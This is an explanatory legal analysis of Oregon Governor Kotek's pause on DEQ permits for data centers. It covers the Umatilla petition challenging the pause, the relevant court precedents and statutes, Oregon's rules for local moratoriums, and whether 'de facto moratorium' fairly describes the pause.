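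Agencies also have to set priorities, and DEQ has plenty of other work, including its backlog of expired NPDES permits. If DEQ had moved staff from data centers to overdue permits for city sewage plants, a judge would probably be reluctant to interfere. But staff are still drafting data center permits. The pause frees them only from holding hearings and answering comments, which they will have to do later anyway.

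The state would have a weak objection to the word "categorical". DEQ continues part of the process, but no new or expanding data center can get a final decision, however clean its generators are. The city and county can also cite the August statement from Kotek's office that the state had no authority to impose its own moratorium, although the state could answer that pausing permits is a different act.

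The petitioners therefore have the stronger case on authority. The state can defend some delay, but it has not yet explained why DEQ may hold back a finished draft permit because of the applicant's type of business.

### One application or a whole industry

DEQ delays individual applications for good reasons. According to the Portland Mercury's *Advocates Cautiously Optimistic About DEQ Decision to Delay Zenith Air Quality Permit*, after a surprise inspection DEQ put off a decision on an air permit for Zenith, an oil company with a terminal in northwest Portland. The terminal could keep operating, but the company might have to fix the problems DEQ had raised.

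That delay was clearly connected to the permit statute. Violations are grounds for refusing a permit, so DEQ needed to know what had happened at the site before it decided. Zenith could also do something about the delay by correcting the problems. Data center companies can't end the permit pause that way, because DEQ has not accused them of doing anything wrong.

The closest Oregon precedent for halting a whole group of applications involves groundwater. In March 1984 the director of the state's Water Resources Department began a proceeding to decide whether the Fort Rock Basin was a critical groundwater area. The director announced that no application to take water from the main groundwater reservoir would be "approved or denied" until the proceeding ended. A farmer named Dinsdale, who had applied for permits, challenged the halt.

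In *Dinsdale v. Young* (Richardson, 1985), the Oregon Court of Appeals explained that the director had relied on an existing department rule. The court held that the rule exceeded the director's powers under the statute to the extent that it allowed the delay. The Oregon Supreme Court later reviewed the case and described that holding in its own opinion, also called *Dinsdale v. Young*.

Its reasoning is still a problem for DEQ. The water director had a written rule and was investigating the resource that the applicants wanted to use, while DEQ has a letter from the governor and is waiting for a new law. The case also suggests that a temporary rule from the Environmental Quality Commission might not save the pause, because a court could find that the rule exceeded the commission's powers.

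Two points favor the state. Kotek's pause has an end date, whereas the length of the Fort Rock halt depended on when the proceeding finished. And the Court of Appeals held that the director's announcement was not itself a rule. If a court took the same view of Kotek's letter, opponents couldn't defeat the pause merely by showing that the state had skipped the procedure for adopting rules.

More recently, a federal judge in Oregon halted a US Department of Defense freeze on wind projects, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*. The judge found that the groups challenging the freeze were likely to prove that the department had missed its deadlines for reviewing how the projects would affect military readiness. As in the data center dispute, an agency had stopped work on a whole class of projects. But the ruling was preliminary and rested on federal deadlines,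 while OPB's account of the Umatilla petition mentions no missed deadline.

### State permits and federal deadlines

The Corvallis Advocate reported that Kotek's letter covers both state permits and the federal permits that DEQ issues. Federal law limits her only if it gives DEQ a duty that the pause violates, and those duties vary by permit.

The firmest deadline is the Clean Air Act's 18-month limit for a Title V permit decision. If a state misses it, federal law requires the state to treat its failure to decide as a final action that the applicant can challenge in state court. The act also gives a state one year to decide on a construction permit for a very large new source of pollution in an area with clean air. A governor's letter could not extend either deadline.

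However, Oregon's data centers hold Standard permits, not Title V permits. A company that keeps its emissions low enough for a Standard permit avoids a lot of regulation but gives up the protection of the 18-month deadline. Even a Title V applicant might have no claim, since the pause is much shorter than 18 months.

The Clean Water Act sets no similar deadline for a state to decide on a new NPDES permit. Federal rules allow the EPA to withdraw a state's authority to run the program if the state fails to issue permits. But a pause of less than a year for one industry would be a weak reason for such a drastic step, and withdrawing the authority would do little to help a company waiting for a permit this winter.

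A company seeking a WPCF permit would have to rely on Oregon law alone. As with a Standard air permit, Chapter 468's general permit provisions leave the timing to DEQ, so the company would have to show that the agency had acted unlawfully or waited unreasonably long.

Congress set states a stricter deadline for another kind of water approval. A state that takes more than a year to certify that a federally licensed project, such as a dam, meets water quality standards loses its right to require the certification. The city of Klamath Falls tried to use a one-year limit against DEQ over a hydroelectric project, according to the Oregon Court of Appeals' decision in *City of Klamath Falls v. Oregon Department of Environmental Quality* (1993). For the permits Kotek paused, data center companies do not automatically get a permit if DEQ misses the July deadline.

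### What a judge could order

The city and county filed their petition in a circuit court, Oregon's ordinary trial court. OPB did not report which county the court is in. State law allows such a challenge to be filed in Marion County, where Salem is, or in the county where the petitioner is based, so the court is probably in Marion or Umatilla County.

OPB did not name the statute behind the petition either, but the request closely matches Public.Law's *ORS 183.490*, which lets a court compel an agency to act if it has "unlawfully refused to act or make a decision" or unreasonably delayed doing so.

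The petitioners probably can't use mandamus, an older remedy in which a court orders an official to carry out a duty. Dinsdale sought it in a separate case to make the water department process the permit applications. In *Dinsdale v. Young* (1985), the Oregon Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of that case because the state's Administrative Procedures Act, which includes ORS 183.490, provided the only remedy. The court later applied the same principle in *Scovell v. Goldschmidt*, holding that a trial court had been wrong to grant mandamus.

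ORS 183.490 can still be effective. In a case about bacteria in the Tillamook Bay watershed, the trial court dismissed a claim that a state department had unlawfully failed to adopt a pollution plan as a rule, but the Oregon Court of Appeals (2024) revived it.

Unlawful refusal is the better of the statute's two tests for the city and county, because the judge would mainly have to decide whether any law allowed DEQ to stop, and the facts are largely agreed. A claim of unreasonable delay would require more evidence about how long permits normally take and why these are late. Federal courts, which apply a similar provision, consider whether the law sets a timetable, whether public health is at stake, and whether faster action would delay more important work. The first two factors would probably help DEQ, while the third would help the petitioners, at least for drafts that staff have already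 finished.

A court order would not guarantee anyone a permit. In the 1970s, the developer Bay River wanted DEQ to approve sewage systems for a housing development on the coast. The circuit court told DEQ to issue the permits, but the Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Bay River, Inc. v. Environmental Quality Com'n* (Schwab, 1976). Under that ruling, a judge who found unreasonable delay could only make the agency work faster, not make its technical decisions. This limit has little effect on the Umatilla petition, which asks for DEQ to resume processing, but DEQ could then refuse a permit on its merits.

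The state may have a better chance with procedural objections. It could argue that the city and county are not the companies waiting for air permits. The city and county can answer that they stand to lose tax revenue, and the city would have a more direct complaint if DEQ were holding back a change to the city's own wastewater permit. The state could also argue that the petition is premature, because the pause may not yet have delayed any of the city's four projects.

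The state could also cite a 1997 ruling, summarized by Public.Law, that ORS 183.490 does not cover a request to change an action the agency has already taken. It would argue that DEQ acted when it adopted the pause. The city and county would answer that they are challenging DEQ's failure to make decisions. If a judge treated the pause as an order rather than a failure to act, the petition might still survive, because a court reviewing an agency order must give appropriate relief regardless of the petition's original form, according to Counsel Stack's *Oregon § 183.486* (2026).

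### The case since mid-November

By 5 December 2026, news outlets had reported no hearing or ruling on the petition, no formal response from the state, and no lawsuit by Amazon or any other developer.

Amazon could probably bring a more straightforward case than Umatilla. It is an applicant, and its draft air permit for Boardman had already reached public comment when Kotek wrote to Feldon. It would not have to rely on lost tax revenue or on projects that might leave. To challenge the pause as an agency order, Amazon might have to file by 8 December, because Oregon allows 60 days for such a challenge and the letter may start the clock. A claim that DEQ is failing to act might not face the same limit, because it does not depend on an order.

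The pause may end before the court rules on it, which would help the state. The petition is dated 232 days before the pause ends, and the circuit court in the Bay River case took 323 days to reach a judgment. The Umatilla case should need less evidence because it mostly raises legal questions, and the petitioners could ask for a preliminary order. But if the judge has not ruled by 1 July, the state can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Oregon courts may still rule on some short-lived government actions that are likely to happen again, which would matter if Kotek extended the pause or a later governor ordered a similar one for another industry.

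## Why reporters called it a de facto moratorium

A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, usually one that a government declares. A de facto moratorium is one that exists in practice although no law or rule declares it. Kotek did not declare a moratorium in October, and the label is accurate only if her permit pause stops developers from building.

### The words that news outlets and Kotek chose

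The phrase comes from the trade publication DCD, whose headline described Kotek as "introducing de facto data center moratorium". The Oregon Capital Chronicle story that The Corvallis Advocate reprinted said Kotek had "effectively issued a moratorium" on new data centers and expansions.

OPB left "de facto" out of its headline, which said Kotek was expanding an existing moratorium. It counted the state land pause as the original moratorium and the permit pause as its extension to private land. That makes the October step sound smaller than it was, because in the state land pause Kotek was acting for the state as a landowner, not as a regulator. The story itself was more careful, reporting that the letter would "effectively pause most data center development" until the following summer. "Most" is accurate because some projects already have their permits or don't need any.

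Kotek's phrase, "time limited pause", is close to a dictionary definition of a moratorium. In September, The Corvallis Advocate reported, she told the rally at the Capitol that she supported a moratorium, but she was asking the legislature to act. By October her office had twice announced that the state lacked authority for a statewide moratorium, so "pause" was the safer word.

### Oregon's rules for local moratoriums

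Oregon has regulated local moratoriums since 1980. The legislature reasoned that a halt to building in one place can hurt property owners there and upset the housing and economic plans of neighboring governments. The *Oregon Revised Statutes* require a city, county or special district (such as a water or sewer district) to give the state's land-use department 45 days' written notice before the final public hearing on a moratorium, hold the hearing, and adopt written findings that justify the halt.

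A city can justify a moratorium by showing that new development would overwhelm its public facilities. The city council in Woodburn, between Salem and Portland, passed a moratorium in September because the city might not have enough water for data centers, according to OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026). A city that cites a shortage has 60 days to adopt a program to fix it. The moratorium can last six months after the program is adopted, with up to three six-month extensions, for a total of about 26 months.

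A city without a shortage must show a "compelling need". For urban land, it must find that its existing rules can't prevent "irrevocable public harm", that the alternatives are unsatisfactory, and that it has the resources to finish new rules while the moratorium lasts. Such a moratorium expires after 120 days. The city can extend it by up to six months at a time, but only after another hearing and new findings that the problem persists and that the city is making reasonable progress. The statute doesn't limit the number of extensions. On rural land, a local government needs a work plan and a schedule, but the 120-day limit does not apply.

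The state's Land Use Board of Appeals hears challenges and can invalidate a moratorium that breaks these rules. The State of Oregon's *Moratoria*, which summarizes the board's decisions, includes a 2015 case that Columbia County lost. The county could not show a compelling need because it had said zoning could deal with the harms it was worried about. The board also rejected the argument that a moratorium would save the county from amending its zoning rules twice.

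A local government must also repeat the adoption procedure before changing a moratorium, according to a 2008 Court of Appeals ruling noted in Public.Law's *ORS 197.520*.

### Hillsboro's 120 days

Hillsboro's city council, for example, unanimously adopted a moratorium at a special meeting on 27 July (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*). Under the rules, the city would have had to notify the state by 12 June to hold its final hearing that day. The moratorium's 120 days ran until 24 November.

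During that time the city would not accept land-use applications for new or expanded data centers, or for large battery storage facilities, if they were the "primary use" of a site. The City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026) defines a primary use as one that accounts for more than 20% of the floor area, original construction value, or electrical capacity of the site, or more than 20 megawatts of that capacity. A chip factory with a 200-megawatt supply could therefore add a 15-megawatt server room if the room stayed within the floor-area and construction-value limits. A 25-megawatt room would exceed the 20-megawatt limit, even though it would use only an eighth of the supply.

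The length of the moratorium suggests that Hillsboro relied on compelling need. If it did, a developer could argue that the city's legal findings fall short of irrevocable public harm. The City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026) emphasizes that the findings "do not conclude" that data centers harm the city's environment or economy, only that there are enough concerns to justify studying the question.

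The city could answer that a data center built in the wrong place would be hard to undo. A 1990 case about the city of Bandon would give that argument some support, because the board accepted that harm could include damage to a city's plan to buy land for a park.

Hillsboro also had to show that it could use the time well. It reassigned staff to the new rules and warned that this might slow work on housing rules. The council scheduled votes for September and October on changes to the city's development code, and left design standards and tax policy for the winter and spring.

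That schedule was always likely to take more than 120 days. The council was due to vote on 17 November on an extension of up to six months, according to The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). A full extension would last until 24 May 2027, more than five weeks before the permit pause ends.

### Whether the permit pause would count if DEQ were a city

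Oregon law used to define a moratorium by a government's actions, whether or not the government declared one. The *Oregon Revised Statutes* (1995) defined it as "engaging in a pattern or practice of delaying or stopping issuance of permits" needed to divide land or build on it. Delaying a permit because the project broke some other law did not count.

The current statute no longer defines the word, but it keeps the idea. A local government that makes a practice of delaying or stopping building permits must adopt either a formal moratorium or a strategy for its public facilities. This rule prevents a city from getting the benefits of a moratorium without the notice, hearing and findings that a formal one requires. The phrase "de facto moratorium" therefore has a basis in Oregon law, and the board has used it in its own decisions.

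The permit pause closely resembles a 1999 case about the city of Stayton. Stayton denied a developer's request to annex and subdivide land solely because the city would not consider annexations until it had updated its inventory of buildable land. According to the State of Oregon summary, the board held this to be a moratorium. DEQ is likewise holding back decisions until the legislature finishes its work. By contrast, the board found no moratorium in 2008 when Grants Pass turned down a project because the streets serving it did not meet city standards. DEQ has not said that the paused data centers fail any standard.

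If DEQ were a city, the permit pause would probably count as a de facto moratorium under this test, because it delays permits that companies across a whole industry need before they can build. But the statute binds only local governments, so it gives developers no claim against DEQ.

The difference in procedure is large. If Kotek had been subject to the local rules for urban land and had given notice on 9 October, the final hearing could not have taken place before 23 November. A 120-day moratorium adopted that day would have expired on 23 March, so she would have needed another hearing and new findings to extend it to 1 July. She would also have had to show that existing law could not prevent irrevocable harm. Her stated wish to "evaluate and digest" the advisory committee's recommendations would probably not have been enough.

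Umatilla's city and county governments have a practical reason not to call the pause a moratorium under the land-use statute. They filed their petition in circuit court, and the law specifically excludes circuit courts from reviewing such moratoriums, leaving review only to the Land Use Board of Appeals.

### "The state lacks authority"

On 7 August, when Kotek endorsed local moratoriums, the Oregon Governor's Office said that "the state lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium". The legislature could pass one, so Kotek presumably meant that the governor and state agencies couldn't impose one without a new law, which is how the Capital Chronicle has reported her position.

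On 8 September, the Oregon Governor's Office repeated that the state lacked authority, but added the word "currently". It also said Kotek was committed to "taking steps within the state's control immediately". She was announcing the state land pause at the time, but this wording left room for other measures.

Whether the October letter contradicts these statements depends on what Kotek meant by a moratorium. If she meant a legal ban on data center development, the letter is consistent with them, because it bans nothing that was previously legal. Developers already needed permits, and Kotek told the agency that issues them to wait. Her office could reasonably argue that delaying permits is a different power from the one she said she lacked.

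If she meant a statewide halt to new data centers, the letter does nearly what she had said she could not do. Most people would probably understand the word that way, since they care more about whether a data center gets built than about which legal instrument stops it. Oregon's land-use law also disregards which instrument a city uses to stop issuing permits.

The first reading is fairer for judging whether Kotek was honest in August, because she was discussing formal moratoriums that cities and counties could adopt. But it supports her legal position only if she or DEQ has a separate power to pause permits. A landowner can usually decline to sell, so the state land pause fits easily within "the state's control". Her office has not named a statute that gives DEQ a similar choice about permits. If there is none, the permit pause would be unlawful even though her August statement would be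 right.

### How well the label fits

The case for the label is that a developer has no practical way to avoid DEQ, on public or private land. Outside Lane County, only DEQ can issue the air permit that a large data center needs before it installs its generators, and DEQ has stopped issuing these permits.

Oregon Rural Action and Amazon agree about this effect, but each has a reason to make the pause sound sweeping. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the permit rules.

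The label fits some projects less well. Companies can still build under permits they already hold, small sites may not need permits, and some projects will lose no time because DEQ is still drafting their permits. The pause is a moratorium on new permits and halts construction only as existing permits run out.

Hillsboro refused new applications but let projects continue if their developers had already applied, whereas DEQ still works on new applications but won't finish the ones it already has. Amazon's proposed site near Boardman could have continued under a rule like Hillsboro's, because the company applied well before the cutoff. The 45-day notice for a local moratorium also gives developers a chance to file early, and Kotek's letter gave them no such chance.

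"De facto moratorium" is a fair description of the pause for large data centers, as long as readers don't take it to mean that all construction has stopped. At least one headline has called the pause a "ban", which is wrong because the pause has an end date and DEQ has not refused anyone a permit.

### How other pauses compare

Oregonians use "moratorium" for measures with very different effects. The City of Hillsboro applies the word to House Bill 4084, which closed a tax break to new data centers but did not stop anyone from building them. A more useful comparison covers who imposes each measure, what it stops, who is exempt and how it ends.

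| Measure | Who acts | What stops | Who is outside it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit pause | Kotek, through DEQ | Final decisions on air and water permits for new or expanding data centers | Sites that have their permits or need none | On 1 July 2027, unless Kotek, the legislature or a court changes the date |
| State land pause | Kotek, through every state agency | Unapproved requests to use or buy state property | Projects that need no state property | On 1 July 2027, unless the governor's office or the legislature acts first |
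| Three-year moratorium proposed for the 2027 session | The legislature | New large data centers | Projects below the size limit or exempt under the bill | After three years, unless lawmakers repeal or extend it |
| New York's Executive Order 62 | New York's governor | Certain discretionary state approvals for data centers of 50 megawatts or more | Smaller sites, some uses such as research and medical care, and most applications complete by 14 July 2026 | When the order lapses or the governor revokes it |

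The state land pause is the weakest of the four because a developer can avoid it by buying private land. In September, local officials in eastern Oregon expected it to have little effect, Sierra reported. A month later, some of the region's governments warned of heavy losses from the permit pause. This contrast is good evidence that the October pause was a different kind of measure, despite what OPB's headline suggested.

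New York's order is the measure most similar to Oregon's permit pause. New York's governor also acted through state approvals, without a new law. But the order is more formal than Kotek's letter and covers only certain discretionary approvals, which require officials to use their judgment. It does not cover approvals that officials must grant to anyone who meets fixed standards.

Law firms disagreed about the label in New York too. Beveridge & Diamond called the state's order the first statewide moratorium on data centers, while Davis Wright Tremaine called it a permitting pause. Lawyers also cautioned that it was not a blanket ban. Oregon's permit pause isn't one either, although it has no announced exemptions and covers some smaller sites.

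A moratorium passed by the Oregon legislature would have a much stronger legal basis than Kotek's letter. Lawmakers could forbid construction directly, instead of relying on a permit that some projects don't need, and they could include Lane County. They could also decide what happens to companies that have already applied, which Kotek's letter left largely to DEQ. Opponents could still challenge the law under the state or federal constitution, but they couldn't argue that the governor had acted without the legislature.
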